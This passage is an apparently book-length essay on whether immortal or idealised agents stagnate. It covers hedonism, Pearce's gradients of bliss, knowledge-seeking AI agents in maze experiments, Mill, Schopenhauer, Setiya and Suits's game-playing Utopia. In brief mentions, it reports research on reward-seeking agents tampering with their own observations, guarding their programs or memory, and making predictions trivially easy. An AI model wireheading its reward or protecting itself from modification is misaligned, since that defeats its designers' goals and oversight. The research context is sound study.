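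Like hedonism, desire theories of well-being can imply that a stagnant life is good. They hold that a person is well off when she gets what she wants. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If well-being consists in satisfying informed desires, counting grass is the best life for her.

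### Gradients of bliss

The philosopher David Pearce wants to give people far more pleasure without making it uniform. In an interview, Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), he proposes using genetic engineering to replace pain and pleasure with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". People would always feel wonderful, but better in some situations than in others, and these differences would guide them as pain and pleasure do now. Pearce would raise each person's hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which that person tends to return.

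Endless, unchanging pleasure is not yet possible. Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016) notes that no licensed antidepressant reliably produces permanent bliss of any kind. But some people are naturally very cheerful, such as Jo Cameron, whom David Pearce describes as a rare genetic outlier. He suggests studying such people to see whether their cheerfulness has hidden drawbacks.

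The proposal looks sound as decision theory. Suppose the woman who likes pizza gets 100 extra units of pleasure every evening whatever she does. Pizza is now worth 120, pasta 117 and going hungry 100. If her oven fails one evening in ten, trying to bake a pizza is worth 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100 = 118, so she still prefers it to pasta. If it fails one evening in five, trying is worth 116, so she still chooses pasta. Adding the same amount to every option preserves the differences between them, which the seasoning removed by making all her meals tie.

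But she would behave differently when her life was at risk. Suppose she has 50 years left, each worth 1 unit, and can go on a voyage that would add 5 units but carries a 1 per cent chance of immediate death. The expected loss from that risk is 0.5 units, so she goes. If each year were worth 101 units, the expected loss would be 50.5 units and she would stay at home. Very happy people might therefore become very cautious, like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, and give up some of the exploration that the gradients were meant to encourage.

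It is also unclear whether human motivation would survive the change. Robinson and Berridge's rats without dopamine could enjoy sugar but did nothing to get it, so a gradient of pleasure has to be connected to "wanting" to affect behavior. A fall from 120 to 100 would have to motivate the woman to mend her oven without making her miserable. Some people are both active and cheerful, which suggests that this is possible at moderately high levels of mood, but it tells us little about the superhuman levels Pearce has in mind.

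Even if the gradients worked perfectly, they would prevent indifference more reliably than they would prevent repetition. If the diner who alternated between pizza and pasta got 100 extra units of pleasure every evening, she would keep alternating. Pearce's proposal preserves whatever reasons she had to try new things but doesn't give her any new ones.

A hedonist might also want to abolish the gradient in her pleasure. If it varied between 95 and 105 units a day and averaged 100, fixing it at 105 would give her 5 more. Pearce expects people to choose ever higher settings, and asks whether we would rather be hedonic billionaires or trillionaires. A hedonist who could live safely at a constant 105 would have no reason to keep the variation unless it helped her discover something better. Gradients can protect an agent from stagnation only if the agent can't flatten them or cares about something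 besides the amount of pleasure.

Pearce does more to answer the worry about value. He insists that a higher set-point needn't change anyone's values, relationships or preferences. Haydn could still write symphonies, have friends and care whether his music was any good, and he would enjoy all of it more. This life is very different from the oyster's or the cake-eater's, and it doesn't require deceiving anyone about the world. Kraut should find little to dislike in it, except that Pearce would eliminate every experience that feels bad, and Kraut thinks sadness and struggle can deepen a life.

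Nozick would probably have a stronger objection. He wanted "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". Haydn's mood might fall from 105 to 95 if his closest friend died, but he would still be happier than anyone alive today. This will disturb someone who thinks grief is the right response to a death, while a hedonist will see only that Haydn has avoided some pointless suffering.

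In an experiment on Nozick's machine, Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill that would give them pleasant experiences without cutting them off from the world, and 53 per cent chose the pill, compared with 29 per cent who chose the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the pill as a choice between pleasure and having feelings that suit one's circumstances. On that reading, participants were almost equally divided on a choice close to the one Pearce offers.

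## What happens to an agent whose only goal is knowledge

Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau studied, only the knowledge-seeker would not keep using a box that could alter its observations. Someone who dislikes the idea of a life spent pressing a button might therefore prefer knowledge to pleasure as a terminal goal. But knowledge has the disadvantage that it is harder to repeat. The woman with the button can have the same pleasure 10,000 times, but once she knows where her keys are, she can't find out again unless she loses them.

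*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Reward-seeking agents need somebody to decide what earns a reward, and Orseau wanted an agent that could work without such a teacher. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) then presented a version for worlds in which some events happen by chance.

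### Measuring what an agent learns

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its world and gives each a probability. Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities,

H = −(w₁ log₂ w₁ + w₂ log₂ w₂ + …),

where w₁ is the probability of the first hypothesis, w₂ that of the second, and so on. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit of uncertainty, four give 2 bits, and certainty gives 0. The information gain from an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. If the woman's keys are equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and she learns that they are in one of the two upstairs, she gains 1 bit. The knowledge-seeking agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most information over its horizon.

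A single observation can also make an agent less certain. Suppose the woman is 90 per cent sure that her keys are in the kitchen and thinks they are otherwise in the car. Then she remembers something that makes the two equally likely. Her uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so her information gain is negative, even though she has learned something. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the new probabilities with the old ones. It is never negative, and here it is 0.74 bits. The two measures have the same expected value before the observation, so an agent that plans ahead will make the same choices with either.

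Successive gains can't add up to more than the agent's initial uncertainty. If observations take its entropy from H₀ to H₁, then to H₂ and eventually to Hₙ, its total gain is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ.

The middle terms cancel, and Hₙ can't be less than 0, so the total is at most H₀. Cohen and colleagues' proof relies on a similar limit for the other measure, but that limit applies only to expected gains. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) illustrates the difference with a simulation of 1,000 observations. The sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, while the distance between the agent's current and original beliefs went up and down, because some observations moved its beliefs back towards the original ones.

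Because the terms cancel, the agent also gains nothing by forgetting. If it erased 2 bits of knowledge and relearned them, the loss would cancel the gain. An agent that counted only its gains could repeat this forever, like the immortal who learns the piano from scratch every thousand years.

### A maze with 100 locations

Suppose a maze has 100 locations, and one of them contains a machine that dispenses rewards. The agent knows everything about the maze except where the machine is, and thinks every location equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so it can never learn more than that.

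Assume for now that the machine always pays out, so one visit to a location shows whether the machine is there. On the first visit, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding the machine and gaining all 6.64 bits. Otherwise, 99 locations remain and it gains only 0.0145 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.08 bits. If the agent finds nothing in the first 50 locations, it has gained exactly 1 bit. If it then finds the machine in the 51st, it gains the other 5.64 bits on that visit. An agent that could check half the remaining locations at once would need at most seven checks, but it would learn the same amount in total.

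Once the agent has found the machine, every action has an expected gain of 0. It has no interest in the rewards, so it has no reason to prefer collecting them to standing still or walking in circles. Because it has no future gains to lose, it also has no reason to move out of the way of something about to destroy it, unlike Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which had future rewards to protect.

### Knowledge-seekers in a simulated maze

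*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, tested approximations of these agents in a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. One machine in the maze gave a reward 75 per cent of the time. The agents could sense only whether the adjacent squares were walls, and they planned six steps ahead. The researchers ran each agent 50 times. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's thesis on the same software, gives fuller results.

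In one version, the knowledge-seeker knew the layout of the maze and that it contained exactly one machine. Its initial uncertainty was slightly below 6.64 bits, since the machine couldn't be inside a wall. As soon as it received a payout, it knew where the machine was, and it then wandered at random because the software breaks ties at random. By step 200 it had visited 77.2 per cent of the reachable squares on average, with a standard deviation of 20.6 percentage points. The runs varied so much partly because some agents found the machine almost immediately, while others searched most of the maze first.

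In the other version, the agent had a richer model of the world. It didn't know the layout, and it treated each square as independent of the rest, so finding one machine gave it no information about whether there were others. By step 200 it had visited 98.8 per cent of the reachable squares, with a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, it passed the machine and ignored the rewards. By step 440 it had seen over 90 per cent of the maze and was still learning from squares it had already visited.

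The agent could still learn from empty squares because a machine that sometimes fails to pay out can look like one. After n visits to an empty square, the agent's probability that the square is empty is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 2/3 after one visit, 11/12 after ten and 0.99 after 98, but it never reaches 1.

The maze was equally complicated in both versions, so the difference came from the agent's initial uncertainty. If each of 100 squares were equally likely to be a wall or open, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible mazes and 100 bits to learn, about 15 times as many bits as in the search for a single machine. The researchers couldn't give their agent a list of all these mazes, because even a 6 by 6 grid has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, too many to store.

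A designer can therefore keep an agent learning for longer by giving it more hypotheses to consider. An agent with too few may stop learning while there is still much it doesn't know. For example, if it has never considered that the maze might have a second floor, it will be certain it knows the whole maze once it has mapped the first.

### Why seeking surprise is different

Orseau's 2011 agents look for observations they consider improbable. One of them values an observation with probability p at −log₂ p, so a one-in-a-thousand event is worth about 10 bits. This is a good way to learn in a world without chance, where an agent that can't predict what will happen must be ignorant of something. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that in such worlds the agent's performance approaches the best possible by its own standard.

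When outcomes involve chance, an agent may be surprised because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the outcome is random even under the true hypothesis. The expected surprise from an observation is the expected information gain, which is the only part that is knowledge, plus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the truth.

Suppose a broken television in the maze shows one of 1,024 patterns at random. Each pattern gives 10 bits of surprise, no matter how many the agent has already seen. Visiting a new location gives only 0.08 bits, so an agent that seeks surprise will watch the television forever. A knowledge-seeker that already knows the patterns are random gains nothing from them, because they don't change its beliefs, so it will explore instead. One that doesn't know this yet may have to watch for a while first to make sure there is no hidden rule.

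Aslanides tested this by putting a source of random observations next to the agents' starting point. According to *AIXIjs*, two surprise-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched it, while the knowledge-seeker explored normally. In the ordinary maze, when the agents knew the layout, the surprise-seekers got stuck on the machine because its irregular payouts were the only thing they couldn't predict. As a result, they collected more reward than an agent that was trying to collect it, which Aslanides couldn't explain.

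A slot machine produces random noise, so a regular player can't predict the next spin, but seeing it will teach her almost nothing about the machine. Anyone who chose novelty as a terminal goal would have to say whether she meant things that are new to her or things she can learn from, because random noise can provide an endless supply of the first.

Seeking knowledge can be dangerous as well as futile. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and that it learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. It might therefore learn what would happen if it jumped off a cliff without having to jump. Some reward-seeking agents explore more recklessly. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers those that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance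 in every computable world. It proves that, unless its world offers nearly maximal reward for ever, such an agent will eventually either bring about its own destruction or lose the ability to do so. The agent can never be sure that an untested course of action isn't the best one, so it has to keep trying everything. This theorem doesn't cover an agent that wants only knowledge, but it suggests that an immortal who plans to try everything once may run a similar risk.

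### Doubts that no observation can settle

An agent may have to stop learning before it has gained all the bits it lacked at the start. Suppose the 100 locations form 50 pairs, and nothing the agent can observe distinguishes the two locations in a pair. It can find out which pair contains the machine, which gains it 5.64 bits, but it can never gain the last bit. *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* (2025) gives general conditions for this problem. An agent can't acquire full knowledge if its evidence is too coarse to separate the possible explanations. Sun and colleagues give a simple example in which the observations depend only on whether some quantity is positive or negative, so the agent can learn only the quantity's sign.

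An agent that is still uncertain but can do nothing to reduce its uncertainty becomes as indifferent as one that knows everything. So a goal of total knowledge can stop motivating an agent well before the agent achieves it.

Other doubts shrink without ever disappearing. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. If they are still green on Wednesday, the agent can reject that hypothesis, but not the same one with a later date. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that emeralds will stay green forever, 1/4 that they will turn blue after one week, 1/8 after two weeks, and so on. After ten weeks of green emeralds, the probability that they will ever turn blue is 1 in 1,025.

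Even a doubt this small can break a tie, so an agent with nothing else to learn would not be indifferent. It would repeat one nearly pointless activity forever, inspecting its emeralds every week just as Bostrom's agent keeps counting its 32 paperclips.

### Starting with infinite uncertainty

The limit on total information gain applies only if the agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is finite. It can be finite even if the agent has infinitely many hypotheses. If the first hypothesis has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the entropy is 2 bits. Entropy is infinite only if the probabilities fall slowly enough. In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues considered every computable world and gave simpler ones higher probability. They made the probabilities of complicated worlds fall slightly faster than simplicity alone required, because a finite entropy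 made the analysis easier. The designer's choice of probabilities therefore partly determines whether an idealised agent has a finite amount to learn.

Infinite entropy doesn't guarantee endless learning, either. If the true hypothesis has an initial probability of one in a million, the agent needs about 20 bits to become certain of it. The number of bits varies by hypothesis but is always finite. An agent with infinite entropy expects to learn an infinite amount across all the worlds it might be in, yet it could learn only a finite amount in each one.

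An agent can keep learning forever if it is trying to discover a quantity that could take any value in a continuous range. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent tosses a coin with an unknown bias and initially considers all biases equally likely. Its expected information gain from T tosses grows like the logarithm of T, so the gain has no upper limit. The agent must multiply its total number of tosses by roughly four to gain one more bit. After 1,000 tosses, the next bit takes about 3,000 more, and the one after that about 12,000. Gaining 20 bits more than it had after the first 1,000 tosses would take about a quadrillion tosses in total.

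This agent always has something left to learn, but it spends eternity tossing a coin to find more decimal places of one number. It is much like Bostrom's pi calculator, and most people would say that both have stagnated. An endless supply of information keeps the agent from becoming indifferent, but doesn't ensure any variety in its life.

Sun and colleagues also describe a world with an endless row of gambling machines, each with more possible outcomes than the last and so more to learn from. The number of machines available to the agent grows extremely quickly. The agent's expected information gain is then infinite, even if the agent discounts the future. They conclude that the agent's goal is well defined only if the total information in the world, or the speed at which it grows, is limited.

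### Mathematics and memory

Mathematics looks like a subject nobody could finish. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem. It shows that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. A mathematician can add that statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged set will leave another statement unsettled. So no computer program can correctly answer every question in arithmetic.

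Arithmetic contains infinitely many truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on, but nobody thinks that these would keep an immortal mathematician interested. Gödel's theorem adds that no single method will settle every question in arithmetic, so she will sometimes need new ideas. It doesn't show that there are infinitely many questions she would care about, or that she could find good reasons for accepting new axioms.

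Orseau's agent would learn nothing from working out mathematical consequences, because it is an idealisation with unlimited computing power and already knows everything that its hypotheses predict. Cohen and colleagues (2020) mention a world that rewards an agent for correctly stating whether the number of the current step is prime or composite. Once the idealised agent has learned this rule, no later step can teach it anything, even when the numbers have a million digits. A person who knew the rule would still have to test each number. People and real machines can make discoveries by working out what follows from their beliefs, so they may still have much to find out when their information gain, as defined here, has fallen to zero.

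Real agents also have limited memories. An agent with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, so in an endless life it must eventually return to an earlier state, with no record of having been there. Once its memory is full, it can store something new only by losing something old. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. For an object with the size and mass of a human brain, the limit is about 10⁴² bits, vastly more than a brain stores. An agent could keep expanding its memory forever only if it never ran out of matter, energy and space.

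### Whether new problems run out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) that a growing mind need never run out of new problems. In one of his examples, working out how to solve a Rubik's Cube is fun, but applying the same method to another scrambled cube is much less so. A problem's interest therefore depends on whether it is new to the person solving it. A more intelligent mind gets bored with a problem sooner because it generalises better. Someone who has mastered the ordinary cube may find a four-dimensional version completely new, while a superior mind would see it as more of the same. But Yudkowsky thinks that each increase in intelligence opens up more problems than it makes boring, just as humans are bored by problems that could occupy apes for years but have found far more interesting ones.

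The number of possible problems grows quickly with the length of their descriptions, since each extra binary digit doubles the number that can be described. But a single method can solve a huge number of problems. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose two 50-digit numbers to multiply, and a child who has learned long multiplication has nothing to discover in any of them. Yudkowsky's argument requires the supply of problems new to the solver to keep growing, and he admits that he can't yet show this mathematically. His evidence is one increase in intelligence, from apes to humans, which is a small sample for predicting what would happen over a million years.

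His argument also depends on the mind continuing to grow. A mind of fixed size can understand only finitely many problems, because their descriptions must fit in its memory. Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit for food, since an immortal could eventually try every combination of taste, smell and texture, even though the number is enormous. Growth postpones the limit for problems, but it requires more memory, and so more matter and energy. Growth also brings back Williams's worry about changing characters, because a mind that had grown for a million years might enjoy problems that mean nothing to the person who chose to start growing.

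A supply of new problems would also not be enough without an interest in solving them. Yudkowsky suggests connecting people's emotions to abstract problems, so that they feel satisfaction at each stage of the work and not just at the end. Orseau's agent doesn't need this, because it values every reduction in uncertainty by definition. People don't value all information equally. Few would want to count the grains of sand on a beach, even though they would gain a good deal of information by doing so.

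### Having knowledge, gaining it and using it

An agent could also value having or using knowledge, rather than gaining it. If it valued having knowledge, its score at each step would be the number of bits it knows. An agent that values using knowledge values it only as a means to something else, such as rewards.

All these agents would search the 100-location maze for the machine, but they would behave differently after finding it. The agent that values gaining knowledge scores nothing from then on and wanders at random. The agent that values having knowledge scores 6.64 at every step for as long as it remembers, so it will guard its memory as carefully as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker guards its program. The agent that wants to use its knowledge stands next to the machine and collects rewards.

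The agent that values having knowledge avoids indifference, but it may never learn or do anything new except to deal with threats. Its designer must also be careful about how the agent measures what it knows. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker could make correct predictions by making its own observations trivial to predict.

The "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner" in Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper usually does whatever it expects to earn the most reward, but sometimes sets off on an expedition to learn something. It is more likely to go when it expects to learn more, so the expeditions become rarer as less remains to be learned. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's performance approaches the best possible in any computable world, as long as the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted. When it runs out of things to learn, it can still collect rewards, though it may end up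 collecting them in the same way for ever.

The German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing valued searching for truth above possessing it. In a theological polemic of 1778, he imagined God holding all truth in his right hand and only the drive to search for it in his left, with the condition that Lessing would always be mistaken. Lessing said he would humbly choose the left hand. He thought that people develop their powers by searching for truth, and that possessing it makes them passive, lazy and proud.

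Orseau's agent would choose the right hand. It would gain the same number of bits from a single revelation as from a long search, and if it discounts the future, it would prefer to have them now. Valuing gains in knowledge therefore differs from valuing the search. A designer might try to imitate Lessing by giving an agent one point for every step at which it learns anything. In the maze, that agent would deliberately choose the slower method, because it could score up to 99 points by checking one location at a time but no more than seven by repeatedly checking half of those that remained.

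Lessing's choice is also hard to accept because it would leave him always mistaken. A detective who was certain to accuse the wrong person would have little reason to investigate. She might still enjoy the work, as people enjoy a crossword without looking up the solution. The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined science surviving in roughly this way in a Utopia where everything was already known. A milder version of Lessing's view is more plausible. The detective may want the right answer and also want to find it herself, so she would be a little disappointed if the murderer confessed.

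Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, thought the highest happiness was possessing the truth, which meant seeing God's essence. He thought those who saw it would have nothing more to seek, but he argued in the *Summa contra Gentiles* that they would never tire of it. He reasoned that nobody tires of something they contemplate with wonder, and that their wonder would never end because no created mind can fully comprehend God.

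This is a stronger answer to boredom than simply denying that perfect knowledge could be dull. Like Gorman, Aquinas thinks that something can hold our attention only until we exhaust it, and he concludes that the highest happiness needs an object that no finite mind can exhaust. His argument is only as good as his theological reasons for believing that such an object exists, and it wouldn't help an agent that had completely understood a maze.

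Aquinas believed that the blessed would see God in a single, unchanging act rather than learn about him bit by bit, so they would learn nothing new after the first moment. They would instead have contemplation, the enjoyment of something already known. People have more modest versions of this. Parfit must have known *The Marriage of Figaro* very well, and he still wanted to hear it again. A person who chose contemplation as a terminal goal wouldn't need an endless supply of new facts, but unless its object were inexhaustible, as Aquinas thought God was, her enjoyment would have to survive satiation and habituation.

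## Goals that end when they are achieved

The knowledge-seeker in the maze lost every reason to act when it succeeded. In the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, John Stuart Mill suspected that success would do the same to him. Mill writes in his *Autobiography* (1873) that he had lived for nearly five years to reform the world, and had congratulated himself on choosing a goal he could always make progress towards but never fully achieve. Then he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted happened that instant. He realised that the answer was "No!" and felt he had "nothing left to live for".

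### Mill's crisis and his remedies

Mill kept working from habit and even wrote speeches for his debating society, though he later remembered almost nothing of that year. About six months into the crisis, he read a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy promises to take his dead father's place in the family. It moved him to tears, and he gradually began to enjoy ordinary things again.

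The episode is weak evidence that success removes reasons to act, because none of Mill's reforms had succeeded and he was already in a mood in which nothing pleased him. He attributed the mood to his education, which had used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the good of mankind. He thought his habit of analysing everything had then worn the association away.

Mill's question was also about joy, which is not the only reason to want something. A mother who wants her children to do well after her death has a reason to save money for them, even though she won't be there to enjoy the result. Mill's answer was so damaging because he had relied on the pursuit of reform to make him happy, and complete success would have ended the pursuit.

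Mill still believed that happiness was the purpose of life, but he now thought people could find it only by aiming at something else, such as other people's happiness or an art they practised for its own sake. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, a paper on why success can feel like failure, finds this a bizarre diagnosis, since Mill had already been aiming at other people's good. This criticism is a little unfair, because Mill had valued that goal partly as a guarantee of a happy life. But Mill's advice doesn't help a reformer decide what to do when there is nothing left to reform.

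Mill had feared that pleasure depends on struggle, so that people in a free and comfortable society would no longer enjoy anything. Wordsworth's poems, which he read in 1828, persuaded him otherwise. They gave him a joy that had "no connection with struggle or imperfection", and he expected this joy to become richer as people's lives improved. He concluded that people would still enjoy nature and poetry, and feel sympathy with one another, when there were no reforms left to make.

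Mill had also worried that composers would run out of music, because an octave has few notes and only a small proportion of their combinations are beautiful. If we ignore rhythm, seven notes can make about 33 trillion tunes of 16 notes. If one in a million is beautiful, there are 33 million beautiful tunes, and someone who heard one every ten seconds would get through them all in about ten years. Longer tunes would add many more, but Mill's fear was more reasonable than it sounds.

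### Want and boredom

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that nobody could escape this problem. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1819), he argues that wanting something is painful because it means lacking it. But a person who gets what she wants too easily has nothing left to want and feels a terrible emptiness. He concludes that life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom.

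In an 1851 essay, translated in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, Schopenhauer imagines a paradise where every wish is granted immediately. He predicts that people there would die of boredom, hang themselves, or start wars, and would inflict more suffering on themselves than nature does now. His evidence is that rich people travel restlessly, asking what amusements each place has to offer. But he describes these people as caring only about making money and never about learning, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people with more interests would behave.

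Wanting isn't always painful, either. The woman who likes pizza may enjoy the smell while it bakes. Schopenhauer admits that looking forward to something is pleasant, but claims that it reduces the later enjoyment by the same amount. On his view, if a pizza is worth 20 units of pleasure and she enjoys 5 while waiting, only 15 remain when she eats it. He gives no reason to think the two amounts match exactly. Even if they do, she enjoyed those 5 units while she still wanted the pizza, so wanting it can't have been pure pain.

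A life that swings between pain and boredom, as Schopenhauer described, would be unpleasant but not necessarily stagnant. Someone who gets bored after each success and then finds something new to want keeps acting and may keep learning. She would stagnate only if she stopped wanting new things, or if her wants were always satisfied before she could act on them.

### Completable and ongoing goals

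Setiya agrees that Schopenhauer exaggerates the suffering. A scientist who wants to solve a problem needn't be in pain, and she can enjoy each step towards the solution. But Setiya thinks Schopenhauer was right that people relate to their goals in an odd way.

To explain it, he distinguishes two kinds of activity. A telic activity, such as walking home, writing an essay or getting a job, aims at an endpoint. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk, spending time with friends or living a decent life, has no endpoint, so a person can stop doing it but never completes it. A woman walking home has a completable goal and doesn't yet have what she wants, whereas a woman who is simply out for a walk has an ongoing goal and already has what she wants.

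A goal can aim at an end point that nobody can reach. Setiya counts listing all the prime numbers as telic because it aims at a complete list, even though the list can never be completed. The goal of Bostrom's pi calculator seems to be telic too. Setiya also counts Mill's goal as telic, because Mill treated reform as a task to finish and set aside, however long it might take.

An idealised agent that finishes one project may have no reason to take up another. Suppose its utility function gives 1 to every history in which it writes a certain book, and 0 to every other history. Once the book exists, every possible future is worth 1, including those in which the agent adopts a new goal, so it has no reason to adopt one. People usually have several goals at once and acquire others without deciding to, though Williams thought their goals would eventually run out.

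Setiya accepts that people may never run out of projects, but doesn't think this helps. The projects that matter most to a person give her life purpose, yet she tries to finish them, and finishing them removes them from her life. He compares this to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye. Living forever would only give her time to finish more projects.

The comparison suits some goals better than others. A doctor who cures a patient loses a task, but she wanted the patient to be healthy, and the patient still is. Regretting that there was nothing left to treat would be perverse. Setiya allows for this, since he thinks completable goals can be worth pursuing for their own sake and objects only when they dominate a life. A doctor who had lived solely to eradicate one disease might be delighted when the last patient recovered, but she would then need a new goal.

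His remedy is to care more about ongoing goals and to treat goals that can be finished as means to them. A philosopher can write an essay in order to study Aristotle, rather than studying Aristotle in order to write the essay. A scientist can solve problems for the sake of working on them, and can also look back with appreciation on what she has finished. On this view, friendship, philosophy and contemplation remain worth pursuing after any particular success, because no achievement completes them.

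Setiya admits that the remedy is incomplete, because people can pursue ongoing goals only through completable ones. Friends have to do something together, and a philosopher has to read a particular book or work through a particular problem. An ongoing goal can therefore fail for lack of suitable tasks. If the scientist found a final theory that answered every question in her field, she could contemplate it but no longer do research.

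It can also be hard to tell which kind of goal a person has. Setiya presents parenting as an ongoing activity in his later book *Midlife*, but a review of the book calls parenting "a peculiar example". Most parents do hope to raise children who will one day manage without them.

### Suits's Utopia

Bernard Suits imagined a world in which nearly all such tasks had disappeared. In the Utopia of *The Grasshopper* (1978), nobody is physically or mentally ill, people have acquired all knowledge, and machines provide whatever people wish for. In the philosopher John Danaher's description on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, anyone who needs a house only has to think about it and the machines will build one.

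Suits argued by elimination that people in Utopia would have nothing to do but play games. They wouldn't need to work, because machines would provide everything. They couldn't do good deeds, because nobody would need help, and they couldn't do research, because there would be nothing left to discover. He thought that even art would disappear, since it draws on hopes, fears and misfortunes that Utopians wouldn't have. Games could still fill their time, because they give players something to strive for without serving any further purpose.

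He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A fuller version of the definition has four parts, which golf illustrates:

1. The player tries to bring about a result that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
2. She uses only means that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club.
3. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in.
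4. She accepts the rules just because they make the game possible. Someone who used a club only because she couldn't bend down would not be playing golf.

Games can create obstacles where none exist. Playing cards are plentiful, but a card game creates a shortage by limiting the players to 52 cards. Technology can't make a golfer's efforts redundant, because she wants to get the ball into the hole herself, with a club.

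Game players also reverse the usual order of reasons, as Setiya recommends, by pursuing a goal for the sake of the activity. A golfer tries to finish the hole so that she can play golf, and afterwards she can play another hole. Suits also described "open games", which players try to keep going instead of winning, such as a ping-pong rally that both players try to prolong.

Suits made a good case that games would survive in Utopia, but a weaker case that nothing else would. Someone might learn the piano there because she likes playing it, without caring whether it is difficult. Mill would expect people to keep reading poetry, and Setiya would expect them to spend time with friends. The philosopher Thomas Hurka agrees with Suits that playing games is good in itself, but thinks it is one of many such goods.

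Suits worried more about people who wouldn't be satisfied with games. In *Grasshoppers in the House* (2023), a review of Suits's posthumous sequel *Return of the Grasshopper*, Sailors explains that Suits considered Utopians who loved work for its own sake. Suits argued that they would be playing a game without knowing it, and called such games "occupational methadone" because they would wean people off work. At the end of the sequel, hard-working Ants beg the Grasshoppers for something to do. The Ants who adapt to a life of games survive, and the rest die. So Suits thought games were enough to live for, but he didn't think everyone could adapt to such a life.

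### Whether Utopians could enjoy their games

Suits urged people to start designing Utopia's games now, in case abundance arrived before the games were ready, but he never described any of them. Yorke, in *Endless Summer* (2017), argues that we can't understand these games. In Danaher's reconstruction, Yorke reaches this conclusion by ruling out games we know. Nobody in Utopia can come to harm, which excludes boxing and Russian roulette, and nobody behaves immorally, which excludes games that depend on lying, such as Diplomacy.

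Utopian games mustn't be boring either. This excludes noughts and crosses, in which two players who know the right moves always draw, and snakes and ladders, in which the players make no choices. Yorke also excludes chess, because Utopians would have endless time to study it.

Danaher thinks these standards are too strict. Utopian medicine could repair a boxer's injuries, and players of Diplomacy don't wrong each other by lying, since deception is part of the game. Even if a machine solved a game, humans might not be able to learn the solution. A game that eventually becomes boring can still be fun until then, so Utopians could play an endless series of such games. But the games would have to differ in ways that interested the players. Gorman had the same worry about new musical instruments.

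Danaher also used to imagine that Utopians would mostly do what people do now, such as building houses or hunting, but for fun. These activities would become games by default because machines could do them instead. Yorke replies that if these games were enough, Suits would have had no reason to worry about boredom or ask people to design new ones. This is a good point about what Suits meant, but it doesn't show that people would find house-building dull.

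Suits may not need to describe the games if his Utopia isn't a plan. In *Utopia and the meaning of life*, Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort (2019) interpret it as a way to think about how to live now. They conclude that people should look for challenges worth overcoming for their own sake.

Yorke's point about knowledge is harder to answer. Suits held that people who know how a game will end are giving a performance rather than playing. If each Utopian knew everything, including the future, she would know the result of every match before it began. Dice wouldn't help, because she could work out how each throw would land.

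Suits answered that his Utopia doesn't require anyone to be omniscient, and that even mind-readers could play cards if they agreed not to read each other's minds. This works only for knowledge that a player can choose not to consult. If she already knows that her opponent has the queen, she can't decide not to know it. His Utopians must therefore have all knowledge available to them while personally knowing rather little.

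The philosopher Steffen Borge accepts that we can understand Utopian games but doubts that they would capture our imagination, because nobody would gain or lose anything important by playing them. People already spend a lot of time on such games, but most have other things in their lives, so we can't infer that games alone would satisfy them.

Danaher suspects that people would find something else to compete for. He thinks they may be able to invent new kinds of scarcity without limit, and that once they have enough food and shelter they may pursue social status just as urgently. Machines can give everyone a house, but status would remain scarce because not everyone can be the champion. If he is right, the struggle that Suits wanted to confine to games would spread through the rest of life. People would have plenty to do, but they might not be living in a Utopia.

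### Bostrom's solved world

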